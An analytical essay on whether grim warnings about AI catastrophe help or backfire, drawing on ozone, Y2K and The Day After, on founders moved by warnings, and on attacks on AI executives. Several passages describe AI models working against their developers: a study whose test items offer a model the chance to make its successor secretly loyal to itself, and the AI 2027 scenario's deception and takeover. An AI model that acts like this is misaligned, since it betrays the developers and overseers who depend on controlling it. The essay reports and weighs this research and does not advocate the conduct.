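But the added words remove the certainty that was supposed to make people believe. Dupuy denies that ε is an ordinary probability and compares it to probabilities in quantum mechanics, but the comparison does little to help someone decide whether to prepare for a flood. Noah is giving an ordinary warning about a risk if he mentions ε, and he is an alarmist if he leaves it out and says that everyone will certainly drown.

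An ordinary warning, such as "you will drown unless you build an ark", involves no paradox. Dupuy accepts that it makes sense but thinks people won't believe it. He supports this psychological claim mainly with anecdotes. He also mentions an English researcher who concluded that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has solutions. If so, Noah might convince more people by showing them plans for the ark than by mourning them in advance.

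Listeners may also take the certainty literally. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy himself criticises the "collapsologists", French writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation. According to Declerck and Macraigne's *Collapse, a Simple Question of Time*, he accuses two of them of closing off the future. His own talk of a fixed future could easily have the same effect on anyone who missed the words about an accident. The philosopher Catherine Larrère, quoted by the Belgian environmental network Réseau IDée, objects that choosing the worst scenario prevents democratic debate, because people don't deliberate under threat of imminent destruction.

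Defilippi (2021), in *L'Horloge de la fin du monde*, suggests the Doomsday Clock as a practical example of Dupuy's idea. Midnight stands for the destruction of civilisation, and the scientists who set the clock have sometimes moved the hands back. The clock therefore works like an ordinary warning that the danger is near and that people can reduce it.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

In a 1936 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton listed five sources of unintended consequences. Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* gives the last as the self-defeating prediction, which fails because people act on it. One of Merton's examples was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would become steadily poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, which helped prevent it from coming true. Merton later wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy.

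A failed forecast is self-defeating only when it would have come true if people hadn't responded to it. A conditional warning doesn't defeat itself. "The town will flood unless we build a wall" is still true after the town has built the wall and stayed dry.

A simple model shows how a warning can help at one level of alarm and do harm at another. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if nobody acts, and a speaker tells the public that it is q. People's effort depends on how large a risk they hear about and how much hope they have left:

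effort = q × (1 − dq).

The number d measures how much bad news discourages people. An effort of 1 would remove the danger completely, so the true risk is

r = 40% × (1 − effort).

If d is 1, people who hear that catastrophe is certain lose all hope and do nothing. If d is 0.5, perhaps because they know of a remedy, they keep half their hope.

| Stated risk q | True risk if d = 1 | True risk if d = 0.5 |
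|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10% | 36.4% | 36.2% |
| 30% | 31.6% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| 70% | 31.6% | 21.8% |
| 90% | 36.4% | 20.2% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 20.0% |

With the more easily discouraged audience, raising the stated risk from 10% to 50% lowers the true risk by 6.4 percentage points, and raising it again to 90% undoes the gain. Someone who compared the first two warnings would rightly conclude that people need to face the danger, while someone who compared the last two would rightly conclude that grim warnings cause fatalism. With the less easily discouraged audience, a grimmer warning always produces more effort. Effort peaks when the stated risk, q, is 1/(2d), so grim warnings can backfire in this model only if d is greater than 0.5.

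The model also contains the kind of forecast Dupuy was looking for. If d is 1 and the speaker forecasts a 31% risk, people do just enough to bring the true risk down to about 31%, so the forecast is accurate.

But the speaker has a reason to exaggerate. With the second audience, claiming that catastrophe is certain would cut the true risk to 20%, if people believed the claim and never learned it was false. An honest speaker could say that the risk is 40% if nobody acts. If people respond as they would to any other statement of 40%, the true risk falls to 27.2% with the second audience and 30.4% with the more easily discouraged one. That 30.4% is only 0.4 points above the lowest risk any statement could achieve with the more easily discouraged audience.

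Nobody has measured d for warnings about AI, and the fear-appeal studies' estimates for very frightening messages are too imprecise to show where effort peaks. Effort could also fall at high values of q because people stop believing the speaker, as some readers of Roniger's fearful article may have done.

### The ozone layer

In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The early forecast was a loss of only a few percent over a century. Yet according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), it worried Americans enough that they gave up CFC deodorants and hairsprays. That destroyed the market for these sprays and gave industry a reason to look for substitutes. The United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols in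 1978, six years before British scientists detected a hole in the ozone layer, according to a timeline from Duke University's Bass Connections.

The news became more frightening in November 1986, when CBS reported a study predicting that Americans could suffer 800,000 cancer deaths over the next 88 years. Scientific American's *The Ozone Hole Showed Humans Could Damage Earth* replays the clip. There were also rumours of sheep going blind, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it has since ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

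DuPont, which had a quarter of the world market for CFCs, identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. But Earth.fm's *Back from the brink* says that American business opposed any ban until 1986, when DuPont had developed alternatives. DuPont may have needed some of those ten years to make the substitute practical, but it also had little reason to hurry while it could keep selling CFCs.

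Fear, expert work and a remedy all seem to have been necessary. Without scientists, nobody would have noticed an invisible gas thinning the upper atmosphere, which strongly supports the third premise. Public concern about their finding then led to lost sales and political pressure, and substitutes made a global agreement affordable. The case supports the second premise less well, because a manufacturer that is losing customers will change its product whether or not it believes in the danger. Consumers could also help by buying a different deodorant, while people worried about AI have no comparable substitute.

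### The Year 2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so in 2000 they might behave as if it were 1900. Governments and companies spent huge sums finding and fixing the fault. Young's *Reflection on Y2K* gives figures of $8.34 billion for the US government and an estimated $300 billion worldwide. When the date arrived, there were only minor problems.

In *Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from organisations that had done little. Computers were already calculating with dates after 2000, and according to one forecast, about 30% of failures would happen early. Yet *Y2K* points out that 1999 passed without serious incidents, even for unprepared schools, businesses and countries. If ten serious failures had been on their way, each with a 30% chance of happening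 early, the chance of seeing none would have been only 3%.

The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* says that software companies sent out corrections worldwide, so people who did nothing benefited from the work of those who prepared. It also says that tests and code reviews had found real problems. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that many date failures occurred but caused little trouble because of the repairs. It criticizes press stories about falling planes and says the real risk was to ordinary business systems.

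Fixes to shared software can explain only part of the result. They would have protected a small firm that used a common accounting program, but not one that relied on software its own staff had written. If the danger had been as great as the spending implied, unprepared organisations with their own software should have had conspicuous failures. Fixing widely used and critical systems was probably worthwhile, but much of the remaining work probably wasn't.

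Expert planning and an available remedy were the main reasons the Y2K bug was fixed. Engineers knew what the fault was, how to correct it and when the deadline was. Fear probably contributed more to the size of the budget than to the repairs. Quiggin thinks this kind of problem encouraged large institutions to overreact, and managers had an obvious reason to be cautious. A manager who overspent would be in the same position as everyone else, but one whose payroll failed on 1 January would have to explain why he had ignored the warnings. Jonas's rule would have justified spending the money, but it offers no way to decide how much is enough.

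### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack and its effects on the people of Lawrence, Kansas. GBH's *Forty years after "The Day After"* (2023) estimates the audience at more than 100 million. Most viewers could do very little about nuclear missiles, so the film came close to testing how people respond to fear when they have no remedy.

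Lowry writes in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* that the film "almost surely" helped to hasten the end of the Cold War. The usual evidence is the reaction of President Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary, quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*, that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war, but deterrence was already his policy. Four years later, after a new Soviet leader had come to power, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union eliminating a class of missiles. The film may have made Reagan more eager to negotiate, but the diary entry doesn't show that it changed his mind.

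Steyaert (1985) studied ordinary viewers. He expected the film to make them less inclined to try to stop a nuclear war, because it frightened them without showing them how to remove the threat. This is the second premise of the argument that grim talk produces fatalism, but his study was too small to test it well. He surveyed 63 students before and after the broadcast. Even if half of them had watched the film, he could have reliably detected only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, over twice the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues later found for fear appeals.

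Schofield and Pavelchak (*Fallout From The Day After*, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. They asked how much people thought about nuclear war and whether people believed their own political actions could help prevent it. These are better questions than whether viewers had changed their views on arms policy, because a film could make people think about war more often while also making them feel powerless. They concluded that reports of several opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's effects.

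The film offered only fear, which did get people's attention. Only governments could reduce the danger, because they had the experts to negotiate a treaty and the power to dismantle missiles. If the film helped by influencing Reagan or his advisers, a survey of students or households could not have detected it.

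## Whether a warning can bring about what it describes

In the model of stated risk and effort, even a warning that destroys all hope does no more harm than silence. Some critics think real warnings can do more harm than that. Talk of immensely powerful machines might tempt people to build them, stories about treacherous AI might teach AI systems to be treacherous, and fear might drive someone to violence. These harms could happen even if nobody gave up, so this criticism differs from the complaint, made by Amodei among others, that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling.

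### The run on the Last National Bank

Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with an invented bank, the Last National, which is sound in 1932. As Everyday Sociology Blog's *The Sociology Everyone Knows* (2019) retells the story, an unusually large crowd happens to arrive at the same time, and people start to fear that the bank is in trouble. They rush to withdraw their money. Because a bank lends out most of its deposits, even a sound one can't repay everybody on the same day, and the Last National fails.

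The depositors can all be acting sensibly. Suppose the bank holds $10 million of deposits and keeps $1 million in cash. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw their money has a good reason to withdraw hers first, even if she knows the rumour is false. Afterwards, whoever started the rumour can cite the bank's closure as proof of having been right all along, which Merton called a "reign of error".

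He applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology. White trade unionists in the United States considered Black workers strikebreakers and so kept them out of their unions. Black workers with no union to join then had little reason to turn down a striker's job.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy covers only predictions that are false at first, and a warning about AI may be true from the start. But a rumour can also harm a bank that is already shaky. If it raises the chance of failure from 10% to 60%, it accounts for most of the risk. For AI, the corresponding question is how much talking about the danger increases it.

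The United States government made bank runs rare without stopping people from talking about banks. It began insuring deposits in the 1930s, so the last person in the queue no longer lost her savings.

### Founders who believed the warnings

Critics of AI warnings argue that talk of machines able to take over the world helped create the companies now racing to build them.

The founders' own words support much of this. Shane Legg, who started DeepMind in 2010 with Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". The founders approached Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped run. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded another early investor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, that AI was dangerous.

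Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI in December. According to Windows Central, emails released in a lawsuit show that the founding team feared Hassabis might use artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine as capable as people at most mental work, to become a "dictator".

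Amodei and others left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first big funding round, which raised $124 million. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing one of his harshest critics, but his account largely matches the history.

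There is good evidence that warnings helped to start these companies. But Altman's reasoning depended as much on the belief that somebody was certain to build AI as on fear of it. He was like a depositor who expects everyone else to run to the bank. Someone who feared AI but thought people could stop it might have campaigned for a ban instead of founding a laboratory.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Google set up its own deep learning team in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and two students showed that neural networks could recognise images far better than earlier programs, and Google bought their company a few months later. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. None of these advances depended on a company founded partly out of fear of extinction. But OpenAI put more effort than its rivals into making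 language models bigger, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the others hurry. Anthropic had trained the first version of its own model, Claude, in spring 2022 and held it back, which can't have slowed the race by more than a few months.

The warnings probably brought powerful AI forward, perhaps by some years. They also inspired most of the early research on controlling it, and without them companies might have built the same systems later with hardly anyone working on how to control them. Suppose the warnings brought powerful AI forward by three years, and each lost year adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The research and caution they inspired would have to reduce the risk by more than six points to outweigh this. Nobody knows the real figures, so the evidence that the warnings made catastrophe more likely is weak.

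Marcus complains that such warnings also attract investors. Fortune (2023) said that the one-sentence statement on extinction "bigs up the perceived power of the technology", and that its lack of detail probably helped it win Altman's and Amodei's signatures. But investors in 2026 can see what AI does and how much customers pay for it, so silence about extinction would do little to deter them.

Wording may still matter, especially with governments. A minister has more reason to build a superintelligent machine quickly if she hears that whoever builds the first one will rule the world than if she hears that nobody knows how to control it. But even the second message would not be enough to hold her back if she were convinced that a rival country would go ahead regardless. An agreement that also bound the rivals would remove that reason to rush, as deposit insurance removed bank customers' reason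 to queue for their money.

### Teaching a model to expect betrayal

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes scenarios such as AI 2027, research papers about deceptive AI, and novels in which computers kill their crews. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, its behavior draws on the descriptions of AIs in that writing. If most of those AIs betray their makers, the model may become more likely to do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and unlike a bank run, it can happen without anyone believing the prediction.

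Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The main difference between the models was what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, with the usual amount of writing about AI.
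- The filtered model read the same kind of text after the researchers had removed most documents that mentioned AI.
- A third model read the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AIs that misbehave.
- A fourth read the ordinary text plus a similar number of invented documents about AIs that behave well when the stakes are high.

The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text and included news articles, research papers and film plots.

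The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Another AI model had written the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. In one, based on AI 2027, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make that successor loyal to the model instead of to the developers. The invented documents described situations like those in the article questions but none like those in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions tested whether what the models had learned carried over to other situations.

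| Model | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing the writing about AI clearly helped. But the filter flagged about 9% of the documents, including ordinary discussion of AI and science fiction about evil machines, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing serious warnings. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs tested the effect of dark text more directly, and the effect was small. The rate of misaligned answers rose by six points on the article questions and didn't change on the textbook ones. A model guessing at random would give the misaligned answer half the time, so a score of 51% doesn't show an overall preference for betrayal.

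Commercial models go through further training before anyone uses them. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same set of about two million example conversations, then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model gave the misaligned answer to 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs.

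Surprisingly, the model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AIs was less misaligned after the further training than the unfiltered model, though still more misaligned than the one with the good examples. The researchers suggest that a model may be easier to train away from bad behaviour if it has seen plenty of it. But the timing seems to matter, because some models that read the bad examples only near the end of their basic training were still more misaligned after the further training.

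The experiment used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a model's choice between two written answers may not predict what it would do over hours of work with real tools. Training was too expensive to repeat, so the researchers could not check how much the results vary by chance. They also left out newer methods that the big companies use, such as training models to reason by rewarding correct answers. The study is good evidence that text about AI affects how small models answer questions, but it only weakly supports the claim that warnings have made any leading model dangerous.

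The possibility that a warning could bring about what it describes gives writers little reason to stay silent. Someone who decides not to publish an essay about AI takeover removes one document from many millions, and also keeps it from every human reader. Developers choose their models' training data and have better remedies. Filtering out such documents reduced misaligned answers, but adding examples of AIs behaving well reduced them much further without removing anything. These examples often showed an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, so the model still learned what the danger was.

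Adding them lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them only in the last tenth of the basic training gave most of the benefit, so a company could try this on a model it already has. The researchers think filtering may still be useful for some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

### Violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI, a group that wants to ban AGI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he had allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and he disappeared, but no attack followed.

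The most serious case came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. He was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Police also looked into whether he had help (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

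Other incidents have a weaker connection to fear of extinction, or none. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the firebombing and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone. That month another man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's employees, but his complaint was about a supposed theft. In September about ten people smashed windows at an AI institute in Montreal, and somebody sprayed "burn the data centers" on a wall. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) links the attack to anxiety about an AI doomsday, but the police statement it quotes gives no motive, and people object to data centres for many other reasons.

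Campaign groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". The suspect had posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, the group behind the London march. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none of the messages openly called for violence, that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he had no role in the organisation. PauseAI banned him after the attack. He had also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to Stop AI, he stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

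Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. PauseAI replies that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Both claims are plausible but untested. The Stop AI case gives some support to each, since the group's co-founder allegedly turned violent despite its commitment to nonviolence, but his colleagues noticed and raised the alarm.

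There are too few documented cases to show that warnings cause violence. Nearly three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. If the suspect in San Francisco was psychotic, he might have fixed on another cause had he never heard of AI risk. Still, his document suggests that fear of extinction shaped his choice of target, and even one successful attack would be a disaster for the victim's family.

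Enthusiasm for AI may also contribute. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. He also said it would be wrong to blame acts of violence on the mere existence of the groups. If they are right, silence from campaigners could make matters worse.

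The cases give a little more support to changing the wording. If a speaker says that extinction is certain and that no lawful effort can prevent it, listeners lose some of their reasons for restraint. Violence wouldn't prevent the catastrophe either, since a company that lost its chief executive would appoint another. It could make catastrophe more likely by discrediting people asking for regulation. PauseAI complained that some commentators were already using the attack to portray the whole movement as extremist. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made it more important to "give people something other than violence to do".

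## How communicators have handled the tension

People who warn about severe AI risks have to alarm their listeners enough to get their attention, but leave them enough hope to act. Prominent communicators have tried five ways of doing this. Some state the worst outcome as plainly as they can. Others keep a moderate tone, tell a story with two endings, pair the danger with a plan or a good future, or talk mainly about harms that AI already causes. Communicators also have to decide how candid to be, because someone who acts on a warning needs to know what the speaker believes.

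### Saying that everyone would die

The best-known blunt warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They add that "the situation is not hopeless", since nobody has built one yet.

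Soares and Yudkowsky deliberately made their book's subtitle conditional. In KERA's *When will A.I. want to kill us?* (2025), a television interview, Soares said their publisher wanted the subtitle to say that superhuman AI "will" kill us all. They fought for "would" because they thought the world was heading for disaster but could still change course.

The "if" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates the chance that someone builds a superintelligence from the chance of catastrophe if they do. Suppose a reader puts the first at 90% and the second at 95%, for an overall risk of 85.5%. A treaty that cut the chance of anyone building a superintelligence to 20% would reduce the risk to 19%, so she can be almost certain that the title is right and still have a great deal to hope for. For a second reader, who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 10% if someone builds it, the same treaty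 would cut the risk from 9% to 2%. She might prefer to spend the effort on making the machine safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the treaty. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, an online supplement to their book, they call for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI "for a long period of time". According to the encyclopedia entry *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

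In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement that would begin with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that governments would control AI mainly through chips, because a handful of companies design and make nearly all the advanced ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware to a monitored facility. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with over ten times that many, starting with GPT-4.

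The ban would be very expensive and could last for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full proposal, asks how governments should respond even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. Under the flood wall rule, the answer depends on how much a long halt would cost and how likely it is to work.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign such an agreement straight away. It suggests that the two countries start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then warn each other about large training runs, test ways of checking compliance, and finally negotiate limits that other countries could adopt. A near miss, public pressure or better-informed politicians might create the political will. By proposing these steps, MIRI offers more than despair, although most of the steps are for governments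 to take.

Enforcement is the most controversial part. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a hostile review of the book, argues that threatening military strikes on countries that break the ban could easily start a nuclear war. MIRI's draft permits only narrow uses of force, and only in an emergency or after other measures have failed. A council would review whether each strike was justified, but it would decide by unanimous consent and at first consist of the United States and China, so either could presumably block a verdict against itself. The reviewer's worry therefore still applies, though anyone who thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone has to weigh the danger of war against that.

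### How readers received the book

The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, lists praise from several former national security officials and from Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he doubted the current path would lead to extinction but still favoured "prudent steps" against the worst outcomes. He took the book's advice seriously despite doubting its central prediction, as the flood wall rule would suggest.

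Reviewers were more divided, and many of their complaints were about the argument rather than the tone. In *Family Medicine*, Huntington (2026) found the tone "not shrill". Collier, in *More Was Possible*, called the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was unfortunately a chore to read, which matters because readers who give up halfway may remember only the title.

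A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that the authors leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Soares often answers the second with an analogy to chess. He told KERA that anyone can predict that a very good chess program will win, even though nobody can predict its next move. The analogy works well against people who demand to know exactly how an AI would beat them. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces, and a good human player can beat a strong program that starts without its queen. An AI might start with fewer resources than its opponents, or more. The analogy also assumes that the AI is an opponent, which depends on how hard alignment is.

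In The Guardian's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The failed prediction is a reason to distrust his confidence, but it isn't evidence against any particular step in his present argument.

The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that anything short of an effective treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". By December 2026 no such treaty existed. The remark fits poorly with "Death with Dignity", in which he gave credit for any improvement in the odds of survival. Someone who can fund an inspection programme but can't negotiate a treaty may conclude from the remark that they have nothing worthwhile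 to do.

Still, the book put the argument in a short form that others could repeat. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours made a video about it. In *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the team explains that its two earlier videos had been "circling the big idea without hitting it head-on". Barnett and his colleagues complained that no standard text sets out the case for AI doom, but conceded that this book comes closest.

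### Amodei's sober middle

Four months after the book came out, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that a country of 50 million people is about to appear, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. The adviser should worry about what this country wants, whether terrorists or dictators could use it, what it would do to the economy, and what else might go wrong as the world changed. Amodei thinks AI like this could be one or two years away, and calls it possibly the most serious national security threat ever.

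Before describing these dangers, he sets three rules for discussing them:

- Avoid doomerism.
- Acknowledge uncertainty.
- Intervene "as surgically as possible", with rules that are simple and impose the smallest burden that will do the job.

He uses "doomerism" in two senses. One is fatalism, the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling. The other is thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way", by which he means using sensational language and calling for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The second sense is much vaguer, and the two don't always go together. An engineer might conclude from calm analysis that nothing can be done, while a preacher might use sensational language about a coming apocalypse and still organise a petition to stop it.

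Amodei believes that the least sensible people dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and caused a political backlash. He considers prophecies of salvation no more helpful than prophecies of doom. But he also thinks it would be absurd to shrug off the danger, and describes his essay as an attempt to "jolt people awake".

Journalists liked the balance in Dario Amodei's essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* said Amodei presented himself as "the adult in the room", between doomsday prophets and reckless accelerationists.

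In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay would do some good among readers who knew the basics and would listen to Amodei because of his position. But he objected strongly to the word "doomerism", which he called a slur, or at least an attack on people instead of their arguments. Amodei doesn't name the people he means, so nobody can check whether he describes them fairly. He says many of them think an AI would pursue a single narrow goal. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the number of goals makes no difference, because an AI with a hundred goals would find power just as useful as an AI with one.

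Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei's restraint means people aren't warned. Amodei writes of "autonomy risks" where he could have written "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". Mowshowitz argues that many people would rather not hear about the danger, and that mild words make it easy for them to ignore it. He concedes that campaigners made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. But he blames the backlash mainly on powerful economic interests and on people who assumed the fears were overblown because nobody had died yet.

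Neither man offers evidence that would settle what caused the backlash. Later events are weak evidence against Amodei's view, since Coxon's posts in September 2026 were blunt and several senators took them seriously. But most Americans were already unhappy with AI by then, and the same posts might have failed in 2024.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Mowshowitz endorses, agreed with Amodei that AI poses massive risks, but objected mainly that Amodei seems to treat a high estimate of the risk as a symptom of quasi-religious thinking. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%. He argues that AI systems doing AI research could quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and that today's methods of control probably wouldn't work on them. He may be wrong, but showing that would require finding a mistake in his argument. Sensational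 people who also give high estimates don't refute it, just as cranks who deny all danger don't refute a low estimate.

Greenblatt also thought that someone skimming the essay might not realise that most of humanity could die. He wanted Amodei to distinguish between what governments should do and what they are likely to accept. Amodei's warning that extreme measures lead to a backlash is a reason to think a measure might fail politically, but not that it is unjustified. A doctor who believes a patient needs surgery should say so, even if she expects him to agree only to pills.

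### Inevitable technology

Amodei rejects fatalism about catastrophe but comes close to fatalism about the technology. He writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", and that the invention of AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. He argues that if one company stopped, others would carry on, and that if every democratic country stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

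This belief could be self-fulfilling, like the one he condemns. If American and Chinese officials each believe that the other side will never agree to slow down, neither has much reason to propose it. The belief may still be true, and Amodei supports it with causal claims that people can examine, namely that AI is enormously valuable and that nobody has a way to enforce an agreement.

The claim about enforcement is weaker than he suggests. His own plan is to deny authoritarian countries chips and use the lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. He writes that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". MIRI's treaty relies on the same bottleneck in chip supply. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they could probably do some of the monitoring a treaty requires. The main difference is that the United States can block chip sales on its own,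 while inspecting a Chinese data centre requires China's consent.

Greenblatt thinks a verified slowdown is possible and that political will is the harder problem. He suggests that each side could destroy a large share of its chips, which would be easy to check. Amodei may be right that governments won't agree to anything like this. But his readers need to know whether he thinks a slowdown is a bad idea or a good idea that nobody will accept, because in the second case they could try to change people's minds.

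### A story with two endings

AI 2027 avoids presenting a single outcome. A small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with writing help from Scott Alexander. Most of the scenario is a month-by-month account of a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In late 2027, the company's researchers find evidence that their best model is working against them, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using the model.

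In the race ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing to China. The model designs a successor loyal to the model instead of the company, and around 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the model and brings in outside experts, who build safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though the committee's members end up with a frightening amount of power.

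This structure counters fatalism well, because the same world leads to extinction or survival depending on one decision. It does less to show readers what they could do, because about ten people make that decision. The whistleblower and the public anger that follows both matter, but most readers will never have a secret to leak. The slowdown ending isn't a programme either, since its authors warn that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they don't endorse many of its choices.

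In May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told an interviewer that he had read the scenario and worried about the kinds of things it describes, three months after mocking "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. He didn't become an advocate of regulation, so the scenario got his attention but didn't change policy.

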